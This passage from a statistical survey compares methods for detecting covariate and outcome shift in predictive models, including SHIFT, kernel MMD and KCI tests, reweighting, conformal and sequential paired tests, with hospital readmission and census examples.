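If the analyst knew the subgroup in advance and tested only its members, a share of 7.8% would require about 13 times as many records in total instead of 164 times as many, because the analyst would only have to wait for enough members to appear in the data. That difference is the reason to search for the subgroup first.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* proves the corresponding limit for a test that combines several kernels. If the affected share shrinks like 1/√N as the total sample size N grows, the test's power approaches a value below one. The smallest detectable share therefore falls only tenfold when the sample size increases a hundredfold.

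Information about the subgroup can improve on this rate. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, studied how to detect a small proportion of rare cells, such as tumour cells, in a blood sample. Their test uses labelled examples of the rare cells to find regions where such cells are common and ordinary cells are almost absent. In simulations, the smallest share it could detect shrank like n^(−0.97) in the easiest setting and n^(−0.65) in the hardest, compared with about n^(−0.5) for MMD. At these rates, a hundred times as much data would make the smallest detectable share 87 times smaller in the easiest setting and 20 times smaller in the hardest, compared with about 10 times smaller for MMD.

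### How SHIFT tests for a subgroup

SHIFT has no labelled examples of the affected subgroup, so it learns a candidate from one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the model's expected loss on records with features x in the source and in the target, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the source and the target. The rise in loss within a subgroup A splits into two parts:

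E₁[ℓ|A] − E₀[ℓ|A] = E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + ( E₁[Z₀|A] − E₀[Z₀|A] )

The first part is due to outcome shift, because it compares the two losses on the same target records. The second is due to covariate shift, because it keeps the source's loss function and changes only the mix of records. If both changes in the first example happen together, the overall average loss rises from 0.20 to 0.46. Under the formula, 0.18 of this increase is due to outcome shift and 0.08 to covariate shift.

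These shares depend on the order of the two steps. Changing P(Y|X) first would attribute 0.10 to outcome shift and 0.16 to covariate shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids choosing either dataset's distribution of X by comparing the losses over a shared distribution, which gives most weight to records that are common in both. In the example, this attributes 0.16 to outcome shift. The shared distribution also ensures the overlap that any comparison of P(Y|X) needs, whereas SHIFT's covariate test must assume that every kind of target record also occurs in the source.

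An analyst using SHIFT sets two numbers in advance. One is a minimum subgroup size ε, as a share of each dataset, and the other is a tolerance τ for the rise in loss. The null hypothesis for outcome shift is that no subgroup of at least size ε has an outcome part greater than τ. Singh and colleagues suggest that in healthcare even one or two percentage points may matter, and that ε should correspond to at least 100 records. The test then runs in four steps:

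1. On the training part of the data, fit models of Z₀ and Z₁ with standard methods such as random forests or gradient-boosted trees.
2. Take as the candidate subgroup all records for which the estimated rise Z₁ − Z₀ exceeds τ.
3. On the held-out part, estimate by how much the rise in the candidate subgroup exceeds τ on average.
4. Recompute this estimate many times with random normal weights on the records, centred as if the null hypothesis were true, and take as the p-value the share of these values that exceed the real one.

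Suppose the error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for a quarter of the records. With τ = 0.05, the ideal candidate subgroup is exactly that quarter, and its average excess over τ is 0.15. If the same rise affected a smaller subgroup, there would be fewer records to average over, but the average excess would still be 0.15. Singh and colleagues point out that MMD, by contrast, doesn't divide by the size of the subgroup.

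A large enough loss can violate the null hypothesis even when the affected group is smaller than the minimum size ε, although Singh and colleagues write that the null hypothesis is true in that case. If 3% of records lose 20 points of accuracy, any group of 5% that contains them loses 12 points on average, which violates the null hypothesis at ε = 0.05 and a tolerance of τ = 0.05.

Step 3 needs a correction for errors in the fitted models, which also cause false alarms in KCI. SHIFT adds a term that removes most of the bias, leaving a product of two errors, one in a model of the loss and one in a model of how much more common each kind of record is in the target. The test keeps its level in large samples if this product shrinks faster than 1/√n, a condition similar to the one the generalised covariance measure requires. In a simulation with a covariate shift but no outcome shift, the uncorrected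 version detected an outcome shift, while the corrected one kept its false alarm rate near 5%. A bad choice of subgroup in step 2 reduces power but doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because the held-out records weren't used to choose it.

The covariate test can also mislead. Suppose X₁ shifts but has no effect on the loss, and X₂ affects the loss but doesn't shift. The error rate is 0.3 for the half of records with X₂ = 1 and 0.1 for the rest. X₁ equals 1 for 10% of source records and 90% of target records. The average loss is 0.20 in both datasets. But in the subgroup with X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 1, the loss is 0.205 in the source and 0.282 in the target, because the shift in X₁ leaves fewer records with X₂ = 0 in the subgroup. To avoid this, SHIFT drops features that are uncorrelated with the loss before it runs the covariate test.

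### From a subgroup to a cause

If either test rejects, SHIFT checks whether a change in only a few variables would explain the loss of performance. For covariate shift, the candidate explanation is that some features changed in distribution while the distribution of the other features given them stayed the same. For outcome shift, it is that the target's outcomes depend only on the source's predicted risk and the chosen features. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate explains the rise in loss to within τ in every subgroup, and SHIFT flags each candidate for which it can't reject this hypothesis. Weak tests therefore flag too many variables instead of too few. Singh and colleagues accept this to avoid missing a possible fix, but a flagged variable is only a possible explanation that needs further investigation.

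Two simulations with four features show how this differs from testing for any change. In the first, the effect of X₁ on the outcome fell sharply, that of X₂ fell slightly, and accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 77.9%. SHIFT flagged only X₁. KCI, which tested whether the loss was independent of D given one feature at a time, found no feature that explained the drop, because conditioning on X₁ adjusts for a change in its distribution but not in its effect. In the second simulation, X₁ and X₄ both shifted, but X₄ barely influenced the outcome. SHIFT again flagged only X₁. KCI and two other tests correctly detected that both features had shifted, but this did not help explain the drop in accuracy.

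Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from 34 census features. The model was trained on Nebraska data, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana, where 40.4% of people had public insurance, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska. With ε and τ both set to 0.05, SHIFT detected both kinds of shift. The subgroup found by the outcome test contained half of the Louisiana records, and accuracy in that subgroup fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables were enough to explain the shift, so Singh and colleagues updated the model for that subgroup using only those variables, then compared this with broader updates. The table gives the AUC in percent.

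| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original got worse | Subgroup where full retraining made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Retrained for everyone, all features | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Retrained for everyone, employment features only | 73.0 | 64.9 | – |
| Updated for the flagged subgroup, demographic features only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did at least as well in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The intervals for 73.0 and 74.8 overlap widely, and the subgroup in the last column is so small that its intervals run from 25 to 59 and from 47 to 84.

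The readmission study is more persuasive because the investigators could check SHIFT's explanation. The model predicted whether patients with heart failure would be readmitted within 30 days. At the academic hospital 12.4% were, compared with 18.5% at the safety-net hospital. SHIFT detected both covariate shift and outcome shift, with accuracy 15.4 points lower in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients. The main explanation for both shifts was the number of earlier emergency encounters. When one variable explains both kinds of shift, this suggests that the variable's meaning has changed. For example, if one hospital counted only some types of visit, its patients would seem to have fewer visits, which shifts P(X), and those with one recorded visit would be sicker than they appear, which shifts P(Y|X). Singh and colleagues examined the data extraction and found that the two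 hospitals' encounter counts came from different procedures. After they corrected this, the covariate test was no longer significant.

SHIFT's first stage can also run on text. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier of toxic online comments, with each comment represented by 768 numbers, and compared comments that mention women with the rest. Overall accuracy differed by only 1.3 points, but the covariate test detected a subgroup with an accuracy loss of more than 5 points (p = 0.00). The outcome test detected none (p = 0.83). Comments in the subgroup were more often about politics, society and race. The true subgroup is unknown, so this example shows that the method can be used in high dimensions but not that it is accurate there.

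### The comparison with KCI and MMD

Singh and colleagues compared SHIFT with the two kernel tests for a shift anywhere in the data in one simulation, with ten features, a binary outcome and a logistic regression model. In the first version, the outcome shifted only for records whose first feature lay outside the range −3.5 to 3.5, which they report as 7.8% of the data. The first feature's coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for those records, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. In the second version, only the mean of the first feature changed. SHIFT used a tolerance of zero, to match the kernel tests, and a minimum subgroup size of 5%. The other simulations had 8,000 records per dataset, but the kernel tests took so long that Singh and colleagues used 2,000 for all three methods in this one. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected at the 5% level, with 95%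 intervals.

| Shift | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, in the subgroup | 0.56 (0.42–0.70) | 0.26 (0.16–0.40) | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) |
| Covariate | 0.94 (0.84–0.98) | 0.00 | 0.46 (0.32–0.60) |

Two details of the set-up conflict with other figures in the paper. The paper reports 25 random draws, but rates such as 0.26 and 0.06 are impossible with 25 runs. The rates and the intervals both fit 50 runs. The paper also gives each feature a variance of 2, which would put only 1.3% of records in the subgroup. A standard deviation of 2 gives 8%, close to the stated figure. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, but the subgroup's share matters a great deal for a test whose signal shrinks with the square of that share.

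The outcome-shift result is more informative. SHIFT's advantage over KCI is too large to be chance, and MMD's rate of 0.06 is what a test with no power would produce. P(X) was the same in both datasets, so the factorisation holds and MMD was testing the right hypothesis but couldn't detect the shift. Dilution explains part of this, since a change that affects 7.8% of people produces only about 0.6% of the MMD² it would produce if it affected everyone.

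The kernel may explain another part. Singh and colleagues don't report which kernels or bandwidths they used. For ten features with a standard deviation of 2, the usual median heuristic gives a bandwidth of about 9. Two records with the same features but different losses then have a similarity of 0.994, so the kernel treats a correct and a wrong prediction as almost the same. Multiplying a Gaussian kernel on X by an indicator kernel on ℓ would remove this problem without having to learn a kernel. Combining several bandwidths would probably help too. In the simulations in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, a test combining five bandwidths, from half to twice the median, had more power than a test with a single median-heuristic kernel. It also had more power than a single kernel tuned with twice as much data.

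KCI's rate of 0.26 is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include its false alarm rate, which could be above 5% here. Its real power may therefore be lower than 0.26.

The paper states KCI's hypothesis only for outcome shift, so it's unclear how Singh and colleagues set up the test for covariate shift. If KCI tested whether the loss was independent of D given X, a rejection rate of 0.00 is correct, because P(ℓ|X) didn't change. If it tested whether X was independent of D, the zero is odd, since even a test that couldn't detect the shift should reject in about one run in twenty at the 5% level. Either way, the result is weak evidence about KCI's power.

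The shape of the shift probably explains the kernel tests' poor results better than high dimension does. Singh and colleagues attribute the results to high dimension, but the data have only ten features. The shift affects a small group defined by a threshold on one feature. Decision trees find this kind of rule easily, while a Gaussian kernel spreads its sensitivity over all ten features. SHIFT also tests only for a rise in the loss, while MMD and KCI test for any change. A mild outcome shift across the whole population would suit the kernel tests much better, but Singh and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

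Work on retinal photographs supports the view that learned features matter more than the choice of statistic. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 images and no outcomes to simulate changes in which patients and images a hospital sees. With 1,000 images for training and 500 for testing, a classifier test detected a shift in image quality in 98% of runs, compared with 42% for MMD with a deep kernel on images of the same resolution. But the classifier used a much larger network. With a small network like the one in the deep kernel, the classifier test's detection rate fell from 100% at full resolution to 18%.

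The simulation is therefore good evidence that standard MMD and KCI tests, with a fixed kernel and a few thousand records, will usually miss an outcome shift that affects less than a tenth of the data. It is weaker evidence about kernel tests in general, because none of the kernels is known to have been tuned, and faster approximations such as RCIT could have used all 8,000 records. It was also an unusually favourable case for MMD because P(X) was fixed. When the two datasets contain different mixes of patients, a more powerful kernel would only make the joint test better at detecting the covariate shift, so the analyst needs a test that corrects for the change in P(X).

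## Tests built to compare conditional distributions

KCI adjusts for the change in P(X) that confounds an MMD test on the pairs (ℓ,X), but its theory assumes that the domain indicator D is random. In the two-hospital readmission study, the hospital each record came from was not random. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and several groups have designed tests that start from two separate samples.

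### A domain label that nobody drew at random

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, accept that comparing P(Y|X) between groups is the same problem as testing conditional independence when the group label D is an attribute, such as gender, of people drawn from a single population. They object to treating the comparison as a conditional independence test when the analyst merges two separately collected samples, because D is then fixed in advance and they doubt that it makes sense to ask whether Y is independent of D given X.

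The theory of conditional independence tests assumes that the records (X,Y,D), where D is the domain, are independent draws from one population. If a fair coin flip decided each record's domain, 2,000 records would contain 1,000 target records on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the sample sizes are instead fixed at 1,000 per domain, the number of target records never varies, and this lack of variation can change how much a test statistic fluctuates.

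Suppose hospital stays average 5 days at both hospitals, with a standard deviation of 2, and X has no effect on them. Let D be 0 for one hospital and 1 for the other, and let the statistic be the sum of Y(D − ½) over all n records, divided by √n. If D is random, the variance is a quarter of the average of Y², or 7.25. If the two samples have equal fixed sizes, the 5-day average cancels between the hospitals and the variance is only 1. A threshold that assumes D is random would then be 2.7 times too high, and the test would miss many real shifts.

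The generalised covariance measure first subtracts the predicted stay from Y, which gives a variance of 1 in both designs. Lee and colleagues prove that this measure behaves the same way under both designs in large samples if the regressions are exact, and that the statistic without the subtraction does not. KCI also subtracts both regressions, so it probably avoids the problem too, although the problem can return when the regressions are estimated.

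For any other test, Lee and colleagues offer a conversion that builds a dataset whose labels really are random:

1. Choose a total ñ slightly below the number of records n. They use ñ = kn, rounded down, with k = 1 + a − √((1 + a)² − 1) and a = 3 ln(1/ε)/(2 × size of the smaller sample).
2. Draw the number of source records from a binomial distribution with ñ trials and a success probability equal to the source's share of all records. The remaining records come from the target.
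3. If the draw calls for more records than one of the samples has, stop and do not reject. For each sample, ε is an upper limit on the probability of this.
4. Otherwise, merge the chosen records, shuffle them and run any conditional independence test.

With the ε from their experiments, 1/√(ln n), the conversion would keep about 13,670 of the 13,983 readmission records, and the draw would fail less than 1% of the time. Yan and Zhang are right that the standard theory does not apply directly, but the conversion discards few records when both samples are large. The converted test keeps its level and consistency in the limit, provided neither sample's share shrinks to zero. It also keeps the original test's faults, including any false alarms due to poor regressions.

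### Smoothing over similar inputs

Yan and Zhang propose a test that doesn't use D as a variable. At each input x, the kernel version of their test measures the squared MMD between the two outcome distributions:

M(x) = E[k(Y₀,Y₀′) | x] + E[k(Y₁,Y₁′) | x] − 2 E[k(Y₀,Y₁) | x]

Here Y₀ and Y₀′ are independent source outcomes at x, and Y₁ and Y₁′ are target outcomes. Few records share the same x, so the test gives most weight to records with nearby inputs. It then integrates M(x) over x with the weight (f₀(x)f₁(x))², where f₀ and f₁ are the densities of X in the source and the target. Yan and Zhang chose this weight because it makes the density estimates cancel out of the formula, which simplifies the computation. As a side effect, a region where the target density is ten times lower counts a hundred times less.

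A local bootstrap sets the threshold. It keeps each record's X and dataset but replaces its outcome with the outcome of a randomly chosen record with a similar X from the pooled data. This preserves any covariate shift, and if there is no outcome shift, the new outcomes follow nearly the same distribution as the old ones. Repeating the resampling a few hundred times shows how large the statistic gets by chance.

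In simulations with one feature, the kernel version's false alarm rate was between 3.7% and 5.9% at the 5% level. With 100 records per sample, its power was 96% when the slope of the outcome on X doubled, 93% when the intercept changed by 1, and 90% when the noise variance fell to a quarter. When the noise variance doubled, the power was only 49%.

Yan and Zhang also analysed 88 measurements of nitrogen oxides in engine exhaust, comparing low with high compression at different fuel mixtures. The kernel test gave a p-value of 0.02 for mixtures below 0.95 on their scale and 0.54 for the rest. They chose that cutoff after plotting the same data, so the 0.02 is probably somewhat too small. The number of computing steps grows with the fourth power of the number of records, and is about 60 million for the engine data and 4 × 10¹⁶ for the readmission study.

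### Reweighting the source

Another approach removes the covariate shift before comparing the datasets. Define the density ratio w(x) as the density of X at x in the target divided by its density in the source. If P(Y|X) is the same in both, multiplying the source's joint density by w(x) gives the target's joint density exactly. Lee and colleagues use this identity to turn a conditional comparison into an ordinary two-sample problem. In the MMD formula, each source record s with features x gets the weight w(x):

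MMD²_w = E[w(x) w(x′) k(s,s′)] + E k(t,t′) − 2 E[w(x) k(s,t)]

In the invented readmission example, 30% of source patients and 60% of target patients are frequent emergency visitors. The weight is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for frequent visitors and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for the others. The table gives the share of patients in each cell. In the last column, the readmission rate of frequent visitors also rises from 30% to 40%.

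| | Source | Source, reweighted | Target, covariate shift only | Target, both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitor, readmitted | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Frequent visitor, not readmitted | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Other, readmitted | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Other, not readmitted | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| MMD² from the source | – | – | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| MMD² from the reweighted source | – | – | 0 | 0.007 |

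The ordinary MMD² is slightly lower when outcomes shift along with covariates than when covariates alone shift, so it does not detect the outcome shift. The reweighted MMD² is zero when covariates alone shift and positive when outcomes shift too.

Reweighting fails when the source has no patients of a kind that the target treats. If the source had no frequent visitors, the reweighted source would contain only the other two kinds of patient, and its MMD² from the covariate-shift target would be 0.21. The test would reject, although the source would have no data on how often frequent visitors return. Reweighting still works if only the target lacks frequent visitors, because their weight is zero and the test compares the remaining patients. Lee and colleagues avoid both cases by assuming that the two samples cover the same values of X.

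Weighting also works poorly when overlap is thin. If 1% of source patients were frequent visitors, each would have a weight of 60. A sample of 200 source patients would contain two of them on average and none 13% of the time. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the number of records divided by the average squared weight when the weights average 1. Here it is about 5.5 patients, compared with 140 when frequent visitors make up 30% of the source.

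The analyst has to estimate w(x), and can do so by training a classifier to predict the domain from X. The classifier estimates e(x), the probability that a record comes from the target, and Bayes' theorem gives w(x) = (m/n) · e(x)/(1 − e(x)) for m source and n target records. Unlabelled records can be used to train it, as they can in KCI's regression of D on X. An error in w leaves some covariate shift in the data, and a test with a large enough sample will detect it as an outcome shift. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate w on separate records and use most of the data for it, 80% in their experiments. Their guarantee for the full MMD version is stricter, allowing the number of test records to grow only about as fast as the square root of the number used to estimate w. An ordinary permutation test is not valid after reweighting, so they set the threshold with random multipliers, much as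 the wild bootstrap does for KCI.

### Ranking target outcomes among source outcomes

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, use the same weights in a test based on ranks. Their null hypothesis is that any shift is only a covariate shift, so a rejection indicates an outcome shift. The method borrows from conformal prediction, a technique that judges how unusual a new data point is by ranking it among earlier ones:

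1. On one part of the data, train classifiers to estimate w(x) and a score V(x,y), which is the density of outcome y given x in the source divided by its density in the target. A low score means that the outcome is more typical of the target.
2. Pair each held-out target record with its own batch of source records, for example 10 or 50.
3. Give every record in the group, including the target record, a share proportional to its w(x), so that the shares add up to 1. Let U be the total share of source records with a lower score than the target record, plus a random fraction of the target record's own share.
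4. Average U over the K target records and reject at the 5% level if √(12K) · (½ − average U) exceeds 1.645.

If there is no outcome shift, each record's share is the probability that it came from the target, given the records in the group but not their sources. Under the same condition, U is uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of ½ and a variance of 1/12. With an outcome shift, target records tend to have low scores and the average falls. For 1,000 labelled target records, Hu and Lei would use about 145 for ranking. An average U of 0.45 would then give a statistic of 2.09, and the test would reject the hypothesis of no outcome shift.

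A poor estimate of the weights w can cause extra false alarms, while a poor score V only reduces power. In simulations with five features, logistic regression and neural networks kept the false alarm rate near 5%, but random forests failed to do so in all four data models because they estimated the weights badly. Hu and Lei suggest checking the classifier's error on held-out data before trusting the test.

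### How the tests compare when the inputs move

Lee and colleagues compared twelve tests on simulated data with ten features. In the first scenario, the outcome is linear in X with heavy-tailed noise, and the outcome shift adds 0.5 to every target outcome. The features are normally distributed, and the means of four of them differ by 1 between the two samples. In one version the features are unbounded, and in the other they are restricted to between −0.5 and 0.5. The average squared weight is about 55 in the first version and 1.4 in the second, so 1,000 reweighted records have an effective sample size of about 18 in the first and 730 in the second. The table gives the rejection rates in percent at a sample size of 2,000, over 500 repetitions.

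| Test | False alarms, free range | Power, free range | False alarms, limited range | Power, limited range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted MMD | 7 | 9 | 6 | 100 |
| Reweighted classifier accuracy | 2 | 9 | 6 | 99 |
| Weighted conformal ranks | 3 | 69 | 6 | 100 |
| Smoothed conditional MMD | 6 | 49 | 8 | 100 |
| RCIT after conversion | 5 | 61 | 4 | 96 |
| Generalised covariance measure after conversion | 4 | 70 | 6 | 93 |

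Reweighted MMD goes from detecting everything to detecting almost nothing when the overlap becomes small. The weights come from logistic regression, which is the correct model for w in both versions, so the likely cause is that some weights are large. The conformal test also uses w but is much less affected, probably because it normalises the weights within each batch and uses only ranks. Tests that don't reweight lose less power.

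The ranking changes with the kind of shift. In a second scenario, where outcomes vary widely for the same X, the reweighted MMD and classifier tests beat the conformal test, which must estimate a ratio of outcome densities. The generalised covariance measure also lost power there. RCIT raised false alarms in about 15% of runs at a sample size of 200, so its results need care in small samples.

Errors in w do more harm when the data have many features. Lee and colleagues drew samples from a dataset of 21,263 superconductors with 81 features, choosing one sample with probabilities that depended on the square of a feature. With weights from linear logistic regression, which can't represent that dependence, several reweighted tests, especially those based on classifiers, raised too many false alarms. Kernel logistic regression can represent it and brought the false alarm rates much closer to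 5%. The same linear model did little harm on a dataset of diamonds with six features.

### Context-aware drift detection

In many monitoring problems, only some variables are allowed to change. A camera system trained on day and night images should not raise an alarm every evening, but it should if owls begin to appear in daytime images. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the analyst name a context C whose distribution is allowed to change, and tests whether the distribution of the monitored quantity S given C has changed. With C as the features and S as the outcome, this is a test for outcome shift. Cobb and Van Looveren note that labels from deployment are rarely available, so in their other examples S is the features and C is the time of day, membership in known subpopulations, or the model's own predictions.

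The statistic is a conditional MMD, and the test has four steps:

1. Set aside about a quarter of the target contexts.
2. In each dataset, use kernel ridge regression to estimate the conditional mean embedding of S given C.
3. At each of the contexts set aside, compute the squared distance between the two embeddings, and average the results.
4. Fit a classifier e(c) for the probability that a record with context c comes from the target. Redraw every record's D with that probability, recompute the statistic, and repeat to get a p-value.

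Unlike shuffling, redrawing D from e(c) preserves the link between context and domain. This is the Model-X approach with an estimated e, so its false alarm rate depends on the classifier. It also treats D as random, so the number of target records varies between redraws.

Averaging over target contexts requires the source to cover every context in the target, but the target need not cover every context in the source. Cobb and Van Looveren call this condition weak overlap. For example, a night-time batch can be compared with a source that contains both day and night images, and the daytime images have almost no effect.

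In their simplest experiment, C has a standard normal distribution in the source, and S is normal with mean C and variance 1. C covers a narrower range in the target. If its standard deviation falls to 0.5, for example, the overall variance of S falls from 2 to 1.25, although the distribution of S given C has not changed. An ordinary MMD test raised many false alarms, while the context-aware test stayed well calibrated. The main alternative, which selects source records to match the target's contexts and then applies ordinary MMD, was also well calibrated here. It was less powerful, especially when the target's contexts formed two separate clusters, because ordinary MMD compares records across the clusters as well as within them, which adds noise.

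The rival test did worse on ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, with the model's predictions as the context. It had to estimate densities in six dimensions to match contexts, and its false alarm rate was no longer correct. The context-aware test stayed calibrated even when the target contained only some of the predicted classes. It detected changes to the images within one or two of the six classes more often than an ordinary MMD test did, but the two tests had similar power when three or more classes changed.

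### Finding the inputs where outcomes differ

A hospital that detects an outcome shift also wants to know which patients it affects. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, test at every input and return the set of inputs where they reject. They fit a kernel ridge regression to each dataset and give each fit f̂ᵢ a confidence bound Bᵢ(x), which limits its distance from the true conditional mean at x. The test rejects at x when

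‖f̂₀(x) − f̂₁(x)‖ > B₀(x) + B₁(x).

If each set of bounds holds at all inputs at once with probability at least 97.5%, both sets hold with probability at least 95%. When both hold, each fit lies within its bound of the same value wherever the true means are equal, so by the triangle inequality the two fits differ by at most the sum of the bounds. The probability of a false rejection anywhere is therefore at most 5%, at any sample size.

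Each bound has the form Bᵢ(x) = βᵢ · σᵢ(x), where σᵢ(x) is small near many records and large far from them. If n records have the same input, the kernel equals 1 there, and the ridge parameter λ is 1, then σ = 1/√(n + 1) at that input. With β = 2, the bound is 0.2 for 99 records and 1 for three. If each hospital has 99 similar patients, the test rejects when the average stays differ by more than 0.4 days. If the target hospital has only three, the difference must exceed 1.2 days. Poor overlap therefore makes this test reject less often, whereas it can make a reweighted test reject falsely.

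The bounds depend on assumptions about the noise and about the smoothness of the true means, measured by their size in the kernel's function space. These assumptions let the test get around the impossibility result. Because the constants are unknown in practice and the theoretical bounds are wide, Massiani and colleagues choose β with a bootstrap, which gives much narrower bounds but loses the guarantee. The basic test compares conditional means, and replacing the outcome with its kernel features extends it to whole conditional distributions. The theory also covers some dependent data, such as measurements whose inputs depend on earlier results.

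With 100 two-dimensional inputs per dataset, the bootstrapped test kept its false positive rate within the chosen level and had error rates similar to those of Hu and Lei's conformal test, even though Massiani and colleagues gave the conformal test the true noise distribution. In another experiment, the two functions differed only in a rarely sampled region. The local test detected this difference more often than the conformal test, even though the conformal test used the exact densities. The conformal test was less sensitive because it averages over all target records, and few of them come from that region.

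### What each test averages over X

Two tests for the same null hypothesis can rank the same shifts differently because they weight the inputs differently. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, arrange the kernel measures into levels. Let d²(x) be the squared MMD between the two outcome distributions at x. If X takes a few values and the kernel on X is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, the levels reduce to

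- level 0: Σₓ d²(x)
- level 1: Σₓ p(x) d²(x)
- level 2: Σₓ p(x)² d²(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of x in a mixture of the two datasets. Level 0 compares conditional mean operators, each of which represents a whole conditional distribution as one object. Level 1 averages the distance between conditional mean embeddings. Level 2 is an MMD between joint distributions that share the same P(X). With a general kernel, each higher level smooths the difference more over X.

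The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which one subgroup's error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so d² is 0.08 for that subgroup and zero elsewhere.

| Share of the data in the subgroup | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |

Level 2 has the same dilution that made MMD and KCI miss a shift affecting 7.8% of the data. Level 0 avoids it, but gives an input seen only a few times the same weight as a common one, even though the estimate at the rare input is much noisier. The operators also require the outcome distribution to vary smoothly enough with X. Moskvichev and colleagues note that researchers had used the operators to measure differences but not to test for equality.

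The new estimator combines a model of the outcomes given X with a model of e(x). It converges to the right value if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough, so one accurate model can make up for a rougher one. The generalised covariance measure has a similar property. The comparison assumes both datasets cover all values of X.

The tests in this section weight X as follows.

| Test | Weight on X | Outcomes needed in both datasets? |
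|---|---|---|
| KCI after conversion | Pooled distribution, with less weight where one dataset dominates | Yes |
| Smoothed conditional MMD | Squared product of the two densities | Yes |
| Reweighted MMD | Target distribution, at level 2 | Yes |
| Weighted conformal ranks | Target distribution, one rank per target record | Yes |
| Context-aware MMD | Target contexts, at level 1 | Only if S includes the outcome |
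| Confidence bounds | None, since it tests each input | Yes |

Every test of P(Y|X) needs outcomes from both datasets. Hu and Lei point out that the target sample can be much smaller than the source. A context-aware test of the features given the model's predictions can run before any outcomes arrive, but it tests a different hypothesis.

### Paired responses that arrive one at a time

Covariate shift is not a problem if both responses come from the same input. For example, a company might run a new version of a model alongside the current one on every request, showing users only the current version's output. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes how to test such pairs as they arrive. Its other examples include comparing a cheap weather sensor with a professional one, and a generative model's output with the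 real response to the same input.

The null hypothesis is that A and B, the two responses to input X, have the same distribution given X at every step. The responses may be correlated, as readings from two sensors in the same place would be. The analyst can limit the hypothesis to a region of interest, such as patients over 65.

The test, called SCPT, uses betting. For each new input, it uses earlier pairs with similar inputs to estimate how the kernel features of A and B differ. It turns the estimate into a bet on the new pair and, like the earlier betting tests, rejects at the 5% level once the gambler's wealth exceeds 20.

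Pairing makes this game exactly fair because, if A and B have the same distribution given X, g(A) − g(B) averages zero at every X for any function g that the gambler chose from earlier data. A poorly chosen g reduces power but does not cause extra false alarms. Unlike the sequential version of KCI, SCPT keeps its 5% limit on false alarms however many pairs arrive. The basic version assumes that the pairs are independent of one another given their inputs, but Zheng and Zhang also develop versions for more general dependence.

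An auditor of language models can produce paired outputs by sending each prompt to both endpoints. A shadow test of two models needs no true outcomes, because it compares only the models' outputs. Checking whether a model's predicted probabilities are still correct requires the true label for each input. The two hospitals can't supply paired outcomes, since each patient has an outcome at only one of them. Zheng and Zhang describe an extension to samples with separate inputs, but it needs further conditions.
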